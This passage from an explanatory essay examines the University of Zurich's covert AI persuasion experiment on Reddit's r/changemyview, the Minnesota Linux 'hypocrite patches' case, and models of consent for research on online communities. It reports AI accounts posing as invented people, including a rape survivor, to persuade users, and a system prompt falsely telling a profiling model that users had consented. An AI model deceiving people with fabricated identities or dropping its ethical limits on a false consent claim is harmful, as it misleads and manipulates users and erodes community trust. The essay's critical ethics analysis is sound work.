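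The results have other weaknesses. The team commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, excluding those that were no longer on the forum. This could distort the rates if unpersuaded posters deleted their posts more often. A delta shows that someone publicly conceded a point, but not that they still agreed a month later. And because the AI could invent a life story whenever one helped, nobody can tell how many deltas it earned by lying rather than by arguing well.

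### The complaint

The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and apologised for breaking the rule. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise, review how it had approved the study, advise against publication, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

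The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. On 26 April the moderators issued a statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), telling the forum's members what had happened.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was good but not binding. According to the moderators,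 the team switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had seen to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

### What the experiment crossed

The experiment deceived people, broke a rule and damaged trust, and each of these can happen without the others.

The posters who replied to the accounts were the most clearly deceived. Someone who answered the supposed rape survivor may have shared something painful of their own, believing that the survivor was real. Readers who never posted were also deceived, and the researchers had no way to find them all afterwards and tell them the truth.

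The rule against undisclosed AI covers more than lies. A bot that argued honestly about teachers' pay, without inventing a biography, would still have broken it, while a human who pretended to be a trauma counsellor would have deceived people without breaking this rule. The moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space", and its members are entitled to want one even if an AI would argue better.

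The damage to trust is harder to assign to anyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The experiment added only about a dozen comments a day, very few for such a big forum, but a few bots can make people suspect many honest users.

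Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commenters are bots, so a commenter picked at random is 99% likely to be human. If 8 of the 10 bots claim relevant personal experience, but only 32 of the 990 humans do, then 8 of the 40 stories, or one in five, are false. A real survivor who describes what happened to her therefore faces suspicion she did nothing to cause.

Undisclosed AI erodes trust that no single member owns. The moderators wrote that "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals". As with a declining language, the members' joint claim is enough to explain this harm, so we need not suppose that the forum has rights of its own. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), also counted the damage to the forum separately from the wrong to the people manipulated. It said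 the experiment had also harmed the marginalised groups that the AI had impersonated and other researchers, who depend on public trust in science.

Nobody seems to have measured whether trust in the forum fell. A reader of Retraction Watch objected that the trust was misplaced to begin with. Anonymous users can lie without AI, but people can reasonably trust a forum where lying takes effort and is against the rules. They have less reason to trust one where researchers can automate the lying.

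### Flawed patches for Linux

A University of Minnesota group had used a similar excuse a few years earlier. Much of the internet runs on the Linux operating system. Developers send changes, called patches, to its core, the kernel, and maintainers review them. In August 2020 the group sent patches that looked helpful but contained flaws, to see whether reviewers would notice. A report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which Machek (2021) quotes on the kernel's mailing list, says the group used false identities.

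In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers apologised and said that discussion on a message board had stopped all three incorrect patches before they reached the code. They hadn't asked permission because the maintainers then "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". They accepted that they had wasted the reviewers' time and committed "a breach of the shared trust".

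The breach created far more work than the three patches had. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. The researchers said that 190 of those had nothing to do with the experiment and were, as far as they could tell, correct. But maintainers can't safely trust that assurance from a contributor who has sent bad patches on purpose.

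Here the people guarding the boundary were also the people being tested, so asking them would have spoiled the result. Companies that test their own security can partly solve this problem by having a director authorise a fake break-in without warning the receptionist. Senior kernel developers could perhaps have approved a test in the same way.

The community has since chosen a stricter rule. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* allow anyone to study public code and messages, but they require "the explicit agreement of, and full disclosure to, the individual developers involved" for active research on developers' behaviour. Taken literally, this means no leader can approve a secret test on the reviewers' behalf. The rule protects reviewers well, but it makes it hard to find out how often they miss a flaw they aren't expecting.

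### Who could have said yes?

In the Zurich experiment, the instructions for the model that profiled users falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model shouldn't worry about ethics or privacy. If an AI needs consent to cross a boundary but believes anyone who says people have consented, that requirement can be evaded with a single false statement.

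The obvious people to ask were the moderators, who are easy to find, know the rules, and say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They also say they would have refused this study. But Reddit's moderators are volunteers, usually appointed by other moderators and not elected by members. They can reasonably turn a study away on the forum's behalf. It is much less clear that they can agree, on behalf of a stranger who posts next week, to an AI lying to that person about rape. Moderators should therefore probably be able to block a study, but their permission alone shouldn't be enough for it to go ahead.

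A vote would give members a say, but it is hard to know who should vote. Four thousand voters would be about 0.1% of the forum's users, and some might be bots. If a tenth of the active posters also left and were replaced each month, only about 66% of the original ones would remain after four months (0.9<sup>4</sup>), so roughly a third of the people in the experiment by then would never have had a vote. And a majority can't consent to deception on behalf of members who object to it.

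A vote on a specific experiment would also reveal it. A Retraction Watch reader, drawing on an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested instead asking people in advance whether they accept a *type* of secret. Members could agree, for example, to one covert study at some unannounced time in the next two years. The reader expected them to refuse, but the researchers would at least have had an answer.

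American emergency medicine has a third model. Someone whose heart has stopped can't agree to try a new treatment, and there may be no time to find a relative. Since 1996, US rules have therefore allowed some emergency research without individual consent. Patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients must stand to benefit. Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where its patients will come from, and publicise the plan before the trial starts. In a trial of a blood substitute in the mid-2000s, people who objected could wear a bracelet to opt out.

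Consultation gives opponents of a trial a chance to change the plan or opt out, but it falls short of consent because an ethics board may still approve a trial that some residents oppose. It works best for a hospital, whose patients mostly come from the surrounding area. An open forum has no such local population, and a notice pinned to the top of it won't reach someone who joins a month later. Unlike in a trial of a drug to restart the heart, publicity might well affect the results, by making people wary of persuasive strangers. Most importantly, someone arguing about teachers' pay is conscious, so researchers can ask for their consent.

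US rules also allow an ordinary waiver of consent for research that isn't an emergency. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list its conditions: the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably happen without it, and participants get more information afterwards where appropriate. The rule didn't bind a Swiss university, but the Zurich study would have had trouble meeting it. Sen and colleagues also compare such experiments to medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Doctors in those trials have to keep the infection from spreading to people who never enrolled, but a public comment can affect anyone who reads it.

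The best arrangement for a forum would probably combine several of these. Moderators could veto a study, members could get general notice that covert studies sometimes happen, and Reddit could show the AI's comments only to people who had opted in. This would need Reddit's help and give a less natural sample, but no one would have to decide exactly who belongs to the forum.

### Edges that communities make for themselves

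The villagers of Törbel could list everyone with a right to the summer pasture, but nobody can make such a list for an open forum, because anyone can register in a minute. The forum's boundary therefore consists mainly of rules about behaviour. Moderators delete comments and ban accounts that break these rules, though a banned user can often come back under another name.

Researchers have applied Ostrom's principles to online communities since the 1990s. In 1996 the sociologists Peter Kollock and Marc Smith used them to study Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, most of which had no good way of keeping anyone out. A few people can waste everyone else's attention in such a group, even though reading a message doesn't use it up. In 2007 Fernanda Viégas and colleagues found that Wikipedia's process for choosing its best articles fitted several of the principles, including monitoring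 and letting participants change the rules. So a community can apparently do without a closed membership if it follows enough of the other principles.

Seth Frey and Robert Sumner's 2019 study of about 5,000 self-governing online communities found that, among the larger ones, successful communities had more rules, covering more kinds of problem, and relied more on rules that gave power to administrators. Ostrom's villagers, by contrast, mostly kept such power among themselves. The study suggests that large open communities can't count on their members to do all the monitoring, though it doesn't show that strong administrators cause success.

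Wikipedia also shows that a community can allow some automated editing without allowing all of it. Its English edition has long required the operators of automated editing programs to get approval and generally to run them from separate, labelled accounts. In August 2025 its editors made it easier to delete pages that showed clear signs of being written by a chatbot and not checked by a human, such as citations to books that don't exist. These rules form a boundary that the editors made themselves and keep adjusting.

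Reddit's communities depend more on the company that owns the site. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks an account to prove a person runs it only when it already suspects a bot. Novaknown also estimates that about 40 cents' worth of bought votes can lift a planted post to where chatbots will quote it. Still, Reddit had already removed some of the Zurich accounts by the time the researchers disclosed what they had done, leaving 13 active. But much of the work still falls to unpaid moderators, which Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes.

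Rules made by AI companies don't fully prevent undisclosed AI use either. By January 2025, OpenAI's policies required people to tell users when they were dealing with an automated system, yet its GPT-4o wrote some of the Zurich comments. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future research guidelines may need to include consulting communities, labelling AI text and banning invented identities in places meant for debate. They think labels alone won't be enough, because a labelled AI can still sound more authoritative than it is.

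### The case for studying people secretly

Defenders of covert research can make a serious argument from studies that few people think were wrong. Economists have sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, identical except for names that suggest the applicant's race, and found that employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names more often. The employers never consented, and the studies would have been useless if they had known the applications were fake.

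The Minnesota test has something in common with these studies. The public relies on Linux and has a strong interest in whether its reviewers catch sabotage, which is a real danger. In 2024 a developer discovered that someone had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux, and had then hidden a back door in it. That danger is a good reason to test reviewers, but it doesn't justify bypassing everyone who could have approved the test.

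The Zurich study is harder to justify than sending employers fake job applications to test for discrimination. Employers who discriminate are doing something wrong that they would hide if asked, and a fake application takes up only a few minutes of their time. The forum's members weren't suspected of any wrongdoing. The researchers couldn't justify the study by saying that hostile governments and advertisers probably use covert AI already and that society needs to know how well it works. Burglars exist too, but that doesn't entitle a researcher to break into houses to see how easy it is. And even if one such study does little harm, fifty teams running studies of the same size would post more than 75,000 comments.

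Researchers can also learn a lot from people who consent to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately exposed people to false claims. The researchers warned them beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and afterwards corrected what the AI had told them. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports that effect even with a bot openly labelled as AI. The University of Zurich's political science department helped fund that work.

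Studies that ask for consent can't fully reproduce ordinary life, and this matters. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks it moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy. This supports the Zurich team's belief that field studies can show things artificial ones miss. It doesn't settle how dangerous bots are on r/changemyview, where people ask for an argument and only the arguer's identity is hidden.

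People who write in public can't expect nobody to read or study what they write. The forum's moderators and the kernel developers both accept this, but they object when researchers go from observing to intervening. Even observation can upset people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that researchers retracted after complaints from the community they had studied. Still, the distinction between reading and intervening is clear enough for an AI to follow in most cases. An AI could have known to stay out of r/changemyview by reading the rules before posting, without working out who its members were or where the community ended.
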